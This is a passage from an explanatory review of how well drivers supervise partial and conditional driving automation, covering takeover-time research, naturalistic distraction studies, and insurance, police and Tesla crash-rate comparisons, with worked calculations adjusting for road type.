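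This fits the prediction that drivers who are out of the loop notice hazards but respond late. The expectation mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues had told the drivers that the system would not detect or respond to any hazard. The researchers had also told the drivers to keep the system engaged as much as possible, and pressing the brake switched it off, so the drivers had a reason to wait until they were sure. Owners of Level 2 cars often have the same reason to wait, because braking usually switches off the cruise control.

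The drivers' behavior toward harmless pedestrians supports this reading. Some pedestrians walked toward the road and stopped at the edge, and people driving manually were more likely to brake or steer for them than people supervising the automation. The supervisors seem to have seen as much as the manual drivers but wanted more evidence before acting.

### When holding the wheel helps

Having their hands on the wheel didn't help the Volvo drivers, but other experiments have found a benefit. Lee and colleagues cite one in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with them off. Pipkorn and colleagues mention another in which drivers dealt better with a car drifting out of its lane when they had a system that told them to hold the wheel if they ignored reminders to watch the road.

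The kind of failure may explain the difference. When a car steers the wrong way, the driver feels the wheel move and may counter it almost by reflex. George and colleagues' drivers reacted fastest when they could feel the automation's steering continuously. But when a car fails to brake for an obstacle, the wheel does nothing unusual, so drivers learn nothing from holding it that they couldn't already see. A rule that drivers must hold the wheel can therefore help with steering errors and still do little to prevent a crash like the one in San Antonio.

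### Takeover requests

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver may have been watching a film and has limited time to respond. This time budget is how long the car would take to reach a situation it can't handle if it kept its speed and lane.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 percent. The largest meta-analysis they draw on, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), found an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages in the individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall figure is only a rough guide. Within an experiment, the times are also skewed, because some people take far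 longer than the rest.

Heavy traffic can delay a takeover more than a phone conversation does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review tabulates, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Reading seems to be worse than talking. In a different, less urgent scenario, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds and older ones 4.3. Zhang and colleagues likewise found longer takeover times among people holding a device or doing a visual task. Someone holding a phone has to put it down and find the road again, which a driver who is only talking may not need to do.

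Zhang and colleagues also found that people respond faster if they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This fits Nkusi and colleagues' finding that drivers who were used to takeover requests reacted sooner even to a silent failure. Averages taken over repeated trials may therefore underestimate how long the owner of a Level 3 car would take to respond, since the owner might drive for months before the first urgent request.

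Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time. In one experiment, takeovers took an average of 2.1 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond, and 3.5 seconds when they had eleven. A short takeover time can therefore simply mean that the driver was in a hurry. Drivers given more time also generally perform better, up to a point. Liang and colleagues argue that giving drivers a very long time causes other problems, because they may see no reason for the takeover request and treat it as a false alarm.

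### Touching the controls is the easy part

Two studies that Liang and colleagues discuss found that the time people need to get their hands and feet back to the controls hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is almost a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer and varies more. A driver may grip the wheel within about a second and still not know whether the next lane is free.

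Drivers who respond quickly can still steer badly after taking over. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers swerved harder after taking over from automation than when driving manually. In another, drivers avoiding an obstacle strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision if the car had been steering for them beforehand.

Researchers don't agree on how to score the outcome of a takeover. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of it, including lane position, sideways acceleration and how comfortable the driver felt. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as the mark of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Abrupt braking may avoid the obstacle ahead but cause a crash with the vehicle behind, which would count toward *w* in the formula for the supervised crash rate.

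An example shows why the seconds after the first input matter so much. A car traveling at 110 km/h (30.6 meters per second) toward a stopped car needs about 67 meters to stop once the driver brakes hard, assuming the same 7 m/s² deceleration as before.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before the driver's first input | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the average) | 83 m | 150 m |
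| 4.3 seconds (older drivers who had been reading) | 131 m | 198 m |
| 7 seconds (a slow driver) | 214 m | 281 m |

If the automated car detects the stopped car and issues a takeover request 400 meters away, the length of the line of sight in San Antonio, even the slow driver can stop in time. If the stopped car first comes into view at 206 meters, as on the Volvo track, the average driver still has 56 meters to spare, but the slow driver reaches it before doing anything. If a vehicle ahead pulls out and reveals the stopped car at 60 meters, no takeover request can help, because the automated car gets there in two seconds and even instant braking would not stop it in time.

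These figures are optimistic because they assume that the request comes as soon as the obstacle is visible and that the driver's first input is full braking, although a first touch of the pedal, at 10 percent of its travel, is not an emergency stop. If the automation fails silently, the driver's reaction time starts only when the driver realizes that the car will not act.

Drivers who take over faster don't always have more time left to respond to a hazard. Dogan and colleagues ran an experiment at 110 km/h, which Liang and colleagues include in their comparison of time budgets. Drivers with a four-second budget took over in 2.3 seconds on average, and those with an eight-second budget took 2.8 seconds. The first group was half a second faster but had only 1.7 seconds left, or about 53 meters, which is too little to stop in. The second group had 5.2 seconds left, or about 159 meters.

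Researchers have most often tested a time budget of seven seconds. At 110 km/h, the request would then come 214 meters before the obstacle, and a driver would have to start braking hard within 4.8 seconds to stop. The average driver would manage this, but about a third of the older drivers who had been reading would brake too late if they took as long as they did in their experiment and their times followed a log-normal curve (a common shape for skewed data). They might well be faster in an emergency, since the scenario in their experiment was not urgent. Still, the calculation shows that an average takeover time is a poor guide to whether a budget is safe.

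Researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times leaves an average margin of six seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. However, as the example shows, a car can't give eight seconds' notice of something it detects four seconds away.

### Contrary findings

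Automation does not always make people worse at noticing hazards. Lee and colleagues report that most simulator studies have found no major differences in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. In their own experiment, people supervising the automation looked sooner than manual drivers at one of the pedestrians who turned out to be harmless, as one would expect if not having to steer frees people to look around.

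In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people did visual tasks for varying lengths of time and then looked up at a road scene. The time they had spent looking away did not affect whether or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard ahead. The researchers suggest that such a hazard captures attention automatically, so the driver doesn't need an up-to-date picture of the traffic to notice it.

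These results are reassuring about drivers who look up in time. They are consistent with the Volvo experiments, because Glaser and colleagues asked people only to press a button when they saw a hazard, and the Volvo drivers who crashed had also seen the object. They are also consistent with the decline that Greenlee and colleagues found over 40 minutes, because Lee and colleagues' drives lasted nine minutes and contained a hazard or potential hazard about once a minute, so drivers' attention had little chance to fade.

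### From the simulator to the road

Takeover times in real cars can differ greatly from those in the experiments. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. This gap may reflect differences in the drivers and their tasks rather than an effect of simulators. Drivers who test cars for a manufacturer are likely to be trained and to have nothing else to do, whereas many experiments deliberately give people a distracting task. Liang and colleagues also cite researchers who concluded that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

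The miss rates for silent failures depend too heavily on the setup for any of them to serve as a general value of *m*. Wang and colleagues' drivers missed about 15 percent after practicing, while Victor and colleagues' drivers, without practice, missed 28 percent of a different kind of failure in a real car on a track with no other traffic. Practice is a particular problem when an experiment repeats a few kinds of failure, because drivers learn what to expect. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes an attempt to reduce this problem by widely varying the severity of steering failures, measured by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

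The evidence that drivers can look at a hazard and still act late or not at all is stronger than the evidence for any particular miss rate. Drivers did this in a real car and in a simulator, with different hazards, whether they expected the car to act or had been told it would not. It is less certain how often this happens to owners of such cars. Nkusi and colleagues' drivers had only about two hours with their system, and the Volvo drivers had 30 minutes, with a test leader in the back seat watching their eyes. Over thousands of miles, owners may have learned their own car's weaknesses or come to trust it more than the drivers in these studies did.

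## Do drivers keep watching the road in everyday use?

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four sets of recordings made over weeks or months of ordinary driving. The drivers in one set had no experience of Level 2 systems, those in two others did, and those in the fourth drove cars without driving automation. Drivers did secondary tasks, meaning anything that is not part of driving, more often and for a larger share of their time when a Level 2 system was on than when it was available but off. Comparing these two conditions reduces the bias from people using Level 2 mostly on highways. Drivers new to Level 2 also took longer over tasks on the instrument panel and center console than experienced users did, perhaps because the controls were unfamiliar.

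An earlier study by AAA (2020), the US motoring association, looked at drivers who owned their cars. Their odds of doing a task that needed their eyes or hands were 80 percent higher when they used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together than when they drove without the systems. If they did such tasks 20 percent of the time without the systems, they would do them about 31 percent of the time with both systems on. A second group, who had borrowed their cars, showed no such tendency.

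The borrowers may not have had enough practice. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues, compared how 82 new users behaved in their first three hours with Level 2 on, the next five hours, and the time after that. Tasks known to raise crash risk, such as texting, became more common from one period to the next while the system was on, but less common while it was off. Some drivers may therefore have been saving their texting for when the car was steering, rather than texting more overall.

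### How habits change over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and MIT published two studies in 2024 of people who borrowed a car for about a month. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers split them into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent on visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone, pressing buttons, eating and grooming.

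| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist on | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 2.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 3.0 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 25.9 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This is true of the last two weeks, but not of groups A and B over the whole month. Weighted by hours driven, their percentages for the month are both about 11 percent with Pilot Assist, against 14 and 12 percent in manual driving. The 20 drivers in these groups used Pilot Assist for a total of only 5.6 hours in the video analyzed, about 17 minutes each, and group B's figure for the last two weeks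 comes from roughly 36 minutes of driving.

The widely reported finding that drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time therefore comes from the nine people in group C. Unlike the other drivers, they were recruited for their highway mileage and had the newest software. Their training emphasized the systems' benefits, while the other groups' training emphasized the limits. After allowing for differences between individuals, the researchers found a statistically significant increase in group C's visual-manual tasks in the first two weeks but not in the last two, so a few drivers may account for much of the increase.

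Most of the increase in group C came from using phones and the car's controls, which took up 24 percent of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with 8 percent in manual driving. But the drivers spent less than 1 percent of the time manipulating a phone, for example by typing. Across all their driving, their phone use mostly consisted of holding the phone. A driver can hold a phone while watching the road, although Zhang and colleagues linked holding a device to slower takeovers. With only adaptive cruise control on, group C spent 18 to 19 percent of the time on visual-manual tasks, close to the manual figures, so the automatic steering seems to account for most of the increase.

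The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people with no experience of Level 2 as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, including 12,161 miles on Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it issued a reminder, then more urgent alerts, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

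The drivers received 3,858 alerts, and only 72 went beyond the first reminder. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders per mile rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to respond before the reminders escalated, and many then went back to what they had been doing. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving was 9 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, as was the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen.

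Four drivers had all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. An alert was a poor sign of inattention, since drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the first reminders. While the reminder was showing on the center screen, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent. Mueller and colleagues analyzed only the time around alerts and did not compare it with manual driving, so their results show how people adapted to the reminders but not how well they watched the road over a whole trip.

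### Would they have been distracted anyway?

People may use Level 2 at times when they would have picked up their phones anyway. Comparing with periods when the system was available but off doesn't rule this out, since a driver may have turned it off because the traffic got difficult.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed 30 commuters around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks as part of a larger project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Each commuter drove one of five Level 2 car models. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told the drivers not to use the automation. The researchers then compared video from that day with video from another day in the same week, with similar weather, when drivers could use the automation as they liked. The people coding the video covered the automation indicator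 with tape while they recorded what the drivers did, so that it could not influence their judgment.

When drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with it on than with it off. This agrees with Klauer and colleagues. But compared with the day without automation, only listening to the radio increased significantly. Signs of fatigue were also more common with automation than when drivers chose manual control, but not significantly more common than on the day without automation.

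The likely reason is that drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they were probably also less willing to text. The new users whom Klauer and colleagues followed drove 4.6 mph faster on average with Level 2 on, which also suggests that they used it more when there was less traffic, although some may have felt freer to speed.

The day without automation included difficult stretches on which drivers might have turned the automation off, so the comparison is imperfect. This should have exaggerated how distracting the automation was, yet the difference was still small. But a study of 30 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and the drivers commuted alone and knew that a camera was recording them.

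Cooper and colleagues also found that drivers used their phones more each week whether or not the automation was on, perhaps because they were getting comfortable in an unfamiliar car. Group C in the Volvo study also did more visual-manual tasks in manual driving over the month. Getting used to the car could explain part of the change in studies that lend people both a new car and a new system. It can't easily explain Klauer and colleagues' finding that high-risk tasks became more common only with Level 2 on.

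Researchers also measured the Salt Lake City drivers' mental workload on longer test drives. According to Reagan and colleagues, workload after weeks of practice was higher with automation than in manual driving, although on the simpler of the highways, workload with automation had fallen since the first drive. According to the project's report, as summarized in *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, recordings of brain activity showed no drop in workload or engagement under automation. People at first paid more attention to their surroundings with automation than without it, but after six to eight weeks their attention under automation had declined on the simpler highway. Supervising may be hard work, as Greenlee and colleagues' simulator drivers also found, and still leave people less attentive once the road is easy and the system familiar.

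### Ready for difficult moments

Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, reviewed video of 18,928 disengagements and found more than 8,000 "tricky situations", in which a crash was at least theoretically possible. According to Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology forum Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of these situations and responded in time in another 4.5 percent. The rest were classed as "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed hazard.

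The researchers concluded that the drivers maintained "functional vigilance". The term covers both detecting critical signals and judging when to drive and when to let the car drive, according to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Someone who eats lunch on an empty highway and takes over before a complicated junction would look distracted in the Volvo study but vigilant in this one.

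The study found that drivers missed nothing, but *m*, the share of failures that supervisors miss, could still be above zero. The researchers looked for tricky situations among disengagements, most of which presumably happened because a driver had noticed something or wanted to take over. If a driver missed a hazard while Autopilot stayed on and no harm resulted, the sample would not include it.

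The tricky situations were also common, occurring about once every 13 miles over the roughly 112,500 miles the cars covered on Autopilot. Most must have been mild, because at the rate in Goodall's larger naturalistic dataset, one would expect only 0.03 airbag crashes over that distance. Drivers could therefore handle every ordinary difficulty and still be unprepared for a rare failure that leads to a fatal crash.

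### What counts as distraction

The studies disagree partly because they define distraction differently. Reagan and colleagues counted eating as a visual-manual task, while Cooper and colleagues classed it as fidgeting and counted listening to the radio as a secondary task. In group B's last two weeks with Pilot Assist, nearly all the visual-manual activity was eating, grooming and similar tasks. Much of that would not have counted as a secondary task in Cooper and colleagues' study.

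Coding video also involves judgment and leaves room for mistakes. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that the ten Volvo drivers who later became group A were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month with Pilot Assist. After finding coding errors, the researchers revised this to more than three times. The 2024 analysis of the same drivers, using a somewhat different list of tasks, estimated that the odds of visual-manual activity increased by a factor of 3.3, but with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change.

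Studies that record where drivers look give more consistent evidence that automation reduces attention to the road. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reviews several naturalistic studies in which drivers looked away for longer with Level 2 on. In one comparison, the proportion of glances longer than two seconds was more than five times as high with Autopilot as in manual driving. But drivers may choose to use automation on easier roads, which could explain part of a difference like this.

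The age of the systems explains little of the disagreement between the Salt Lake City and Volvo studies, because both used cars from around 2017 to 2019, and nine of the 30 Salt Lake City drivers had a Volvo with Pilot Assist. But the age of the systems does limit what we can learn from either study about newer cars, many of which use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a study that should help, using recordings of more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. One aim is to find out whether people turn on Level 2 because they are about to do something distracting or are getting drowsy.

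### From distraction to crashes

*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports from an early naturalistic study that, in manual driving, a single glance away from the road of more than two seconds significantly raises the risk of a crash. A later and larger study found that shorter glances preceded most rear-end crashes. Counting only long glances misses much of the risk, because short glances are much more common and even a short one is dangerous if the car ahead brakes at that moment.

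These relationships may not hold when the car is steering and keeping its distance. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that, other things being equal, a secondary task should be safer with that support than without it, though nobody has demonstrated this. But drivers may become so much less attentive that they cancel out any benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manual driver misses 5 of every 100 hazards, and that distraction triples this miss rate to 15 percent when Level 2 is on. If the car handles 80 of the hazards itself, the driver misses 3 of the remaining 20, which is better than driving manually, but if it handles only 50, the driver misses 7.5, which is worse. The car has to handle two-thirds of the hazards to break even. In general, if distraction multiplies the miss rate by *k*, the car has to handle a share of at least 1 − 1/*k* to make up for it.

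A Level 2 car has to handle more of the hazards to match a manual driver whose car has protective automation. If emergency braking caught half of the manual driver's misses, 2.5 would remain, and the Level 2 car would have to handle 83 percent of the hazards to do as well. This assumes that emergency braking doesn't help with the hazards the Level 2 system fails to handle, just as it didn't help in San Antonio.

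None of these studies measured the share of hazards that the car handled. The calculation also assumes that the hazards left to the driver are no harder to notice than those the car handles, and that a driver who notices one responds properly. On the Volvo test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object they were looking at, and they would have counted as attentive in a study of distraction.

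Counting crashes would avoid these assumptions, but the camera studies are far too small for that. The video analyzed in the Volvo study covers only about 8,600 miles of driving by 29 people.

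## Do cars with driver-supervised automation crash less?

Police and insurance records cover millions of vehicles, so researchers can use them to count crashes instead of studying where drivers look. These records usually show which systems a car has, but not which were on when it crashed. Cars with a Level 2 system usually also have automatic emergency braking, so a useful study has to test whether Level 2 prevents crashes that emergency braking alone would not.

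Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool data, matched equipment records to 21.2 million police-reported crashes. Cars with emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction grew from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models (MITRE, 2025). A follow-up, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by only 9 percent.

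### BMW and Nissan

In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organization, compared insurance claims for cars of the same models with different equipment. The table shows the reduction in claims for damage to other people's property, such as a car hit from behind, compared with cars that had none of the listed systems.

| Equipment | Nissan Rogue, 2017–2019 | BMW and Mini, 2013–2017 |
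|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% | 13% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further reduction | 25% |
| The same, plus automatic steering (Level 2) | No further reduction | No further reduction |

Better emergency braking, rather than adaptive cruise control, could explain all of BMW's 25 percent difference. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at any speed rather than only up to 35 mph.

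Insurance claims include many parking-lot bumps, which a highway system can't prevent, and HLDI's data don't show where a crash happened. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 US states on the same Nissan and BMW models. She counted only crashes that Level 2 might prevent, in which a car hit the one ahead or drifted out of its lane, and divided their number by miles driven, estimated from odometer readings. She also adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

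Compared with Rogues without emergency braking, Rogues with emergency braking alone had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes on freeways, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, had 62 percent fewer. The Level 2 cars had 26 percent fewer of these crashes than the cars with emergency braking alone, a ratio of 0.74. The next table gives this ratio for six of Cicchino's comparisons between Level 2 cars and cars with only the matching protective system. That system is emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for the rest.

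| Crashes compared | Level 2 rate ÷ protective system only | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end, freeways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Nissan, rear-end, roads up to 35 mph | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Nissan, lane departure, freeways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Nissan, lane departure, roads up to 35 mph | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Nissan, lane departure, freeways in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35–0.94 |
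| BMW, lane departure, freeways | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

### The check on slow roads

The freeway results don't establish that ProPILOT Assist prevents about a quarter of these crashes, because the Level 2 Rogues did even better on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, it can't keep the car centered unless there is another vehicle to follow. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least the slow-road difference, and it may explain the freeway difference too.

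Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. Many Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated poor, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones (IIHS, 2024). Headlights can't explain much of the rear-end result, because taillights make the car ahead visible in the dark. People who pay extra for an optional driving system may also drive differently from those who don't.

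If the slow-road ratio measures how much these cars and owners differ from the others, dividing by it removes that difference. For rear-end crashes this gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.30, or 30 percent more crashes on freeways than expected. For lane departures it gives 1.09. But the confidence intervals are wide (roughly 0.8 to 2.0 for rear-end crashes and 0.7 to 1.7 for lane departures), so the results are consistent with anything from a useful benefit to serious harm.

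This check is imperfect because odometers don't record which roads a car was on, so Cicchino had to divide both freeway and slow-road crashes by total miles. People who drive mostly on freeways have the most reason to buy a system designed for freeways. If they bought it more often than other drivers did, the freeway crash rate of cars with the system would look too high and their slow-road rate too low, which could hide a real benefit.

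Drivers' limited use of these systems is another reason to doubt that ProPILOT Assist caused the 26 percent difference. In a field test that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's Level 2 system on for 8 to 20 percent of their freeway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT Assist for 20 percent of their freeway miles, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, a system that prevented every crash while it was on would reduce the total by only 20 percent.

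Low use could also hide a real effect. If the system is on for a fifth of the miles, halving the crash rate during those miles would reduce total crashes by 10 percent, and doubling it would add 20 percent. Either change would be hard to detect in a study with 69 lane departures among the Level 2 Rogues. A study of GM's Super Cruise, also limited to freeways, found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without it, but in another dataset, nobody had ever used the system in 28 percent of the equipped cars.

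IIHS's president, David Harkey, nevertheless compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. The comparison is fair in that buyers can't count on a safety benefit, but the BMW and Nissan data can't rule out that the systems prevent or cause crashes while they are on. These systems are also early designs, and newer ones may do better. The potential gain from a freeway system is small, though, because only 6 percent of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates.

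### Tesla's miles per crash

A study that records when the system is on avoids the problem of low use. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. But it doesn't collect the miles driven, as Senator Markey's office (2026) points out in a letter to the agency, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports. Tesla publishes both crashes and miles for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights.

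Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* summarizes Tesla's safety report as of October 27, 2026. The report covers twelve months in North America, during which Teslas with FSD on drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6.01 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.03 million |
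| Tesla driven manually, without them (built before 2014) | 0.85 million |
| Average US vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 0.66 million |

A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. Tesla counts these collisions regardless of who was at fault, and attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. The active safety features include automatic emergency braking.

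Tesla reports that cars using FSD go nine times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. Manually driven Teslas already go three times as far as the average, so FSD can account for at most a further threefold increase.

Much of the first factor probably comes from how Tesla calculates the average. It divides all US vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many such crashes don't set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid an earlier version of the comparison for Reuters (2026) using airbag crashes on both sides, a claimed tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. If the same correction applies to the latest figures, the average US vehicle goes about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, the same as a manually driven Tesla. The average US vehicle is also 12.8 years old, compared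 with 4.1 for the average Tesla, which means many other vehicles lack emergency braking.

Tesla defends its choice by saying the alternatives were worse, since one federal dataset consists mostly of minor crashes and another only of fatal ones. It also acknowledges that its estimate could be too high or too low, partly because many crashes go unreported. Its main argument rests on comparing FSD with manual driving in its own fleet, not on the US average. Tesla considers this comparison the most valid because the cars, sensors and definition of a collision are the same. It is also the more useful comparison here, since the manual drivers have protective automation.

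### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Even within one fleet, people use automation more on some roads than others. Goodall's re-analysis of Tesla's older Autopilot figures shows how much this can affect comparisons of crash rates. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it. But 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30 percent of miles without it, and Goodall assumed that cars crash 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

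If *r* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, its overall rate is 0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r*, or 1.07*r*. Setting this equal to 23.9 gives *r* = 22.3. Typical US drivers in Goodall's data drove 28 percent of their miles on freeways, and on that mix of roads Autopilot's rate would be 0.28*r* + 0.72 × 2.01*r*, or 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51 percent to 22 percent. Across all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced the average advantage from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two of them Autopilot had a higher adjusted crash rate than manual driving.

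Adjusting for the relatively small share of young drivers among Tesla owners raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent. This matters for comparisons with the general public, but Goodall had to apply the same age distribution to driving with and without Autopilot, so the adjustment couldn't show whether older or younger owners use Autopilot more.

Tesla has published collision rates for FSD on each type of road, so there is no need to use figures from other drivers. It published them to support its application for European approval, in an online dashboard of safety data called *Article 39*. The table covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. Its last two rows combine the types of road.

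| Road | Collisions with FSD | FSD, per million miles | Manual with active safety, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower |
| Local street | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower |
| All roads, as driven | 382 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% lower |
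| All roads, if FSD had the manual mix | | 0.26 | 0.51 | 48% lower |

With FSD, the choice of roads explains only part of the gap. Drivers covered 63 percent of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46 percent of their manual miles. That difference is much smaller than with Autopilot.

The dashboard also makes Autopilot's record look worse. Manually driven Teslas had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, while Goodall assumed 2.01 times. Using 3.5 in the same calculation changes Autopilot's crash rate from an average of 10 percent lower than manual driving to about a third higher. This shows how much the adjusted result depends on one number taken from another source. It isn't a finding about Autopilot, because the two datasets define fast roads differently and are years apart.

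### What could explain the remaining gap

Tesla acknowledges that it has not controlled for weather, traffic, time of day or how difficult the driving was. Drivers may turn FSD off when conditions get worse, as the Salt Lake City commuters did with their systems. On highways, FSD's collision rate was 60 percent below the manual rate from January to March 2025, but only 39 percent below it from April to October. People taking over in snow could explain this difference, but it could also be chance, because there were only 25 FSD collisions in the winter months.

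The cars and drivers may also differ. Tesla took the FSD figures only from cars with its Hardware 4 computer, but the manual figures also include older cars and presumably owners who never use FSD. The five-second rule could also affect the comparison, because if a driver takes over from FSD in a bad situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts a manual crash. NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was last on, so it includes crashes that the system had nothing to do with. IIHS has asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was on immediately before impact.

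These differences would have to be large to explain the whole 48 percent. If a fifth of manual miles were in difficult conditions in which nobody used FSD, crashes would have to be between five and six times as frequent in those conditions as in the rest to produce the whole gap without any effect from FSD. That would be a large effect for weather alone, but several smaller differences could add up to it.

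The change in FSD's collision rate over time supports Tesla's view. In 2024, the rate was only 13 percent below the manual rate on urban collectors and no lower on local streets. By 2025, it was 50 percent lower on urban collectors and 40 percent lower on local streets. Better software is a simpler explanation for this change than drivers' choice of easy conditions. For that choice to explain the whole gap, drivers would have had to become much choosier within a year, during which FSD mileage more than quadrupled. However, FSD's highway rate did not improve, and the 2024 figure for local streets is based on 14 collisions.

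Even if FSD does reduce crashes, that would not show that it drives better than people. The figure of 6 million miles per collision is for FSD with a person watching, or *f* × *m* + *w* in the formula used earlier, and that person may prevent many crashes. Former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen videos in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized pedestrians in crosswalks. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla might soon let people text while using FSD, depending on its safety statistics. But a low crash rate among drivers who have to watch the road can't show how often they would crash if they stopped watching.

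### Regulators and insurers

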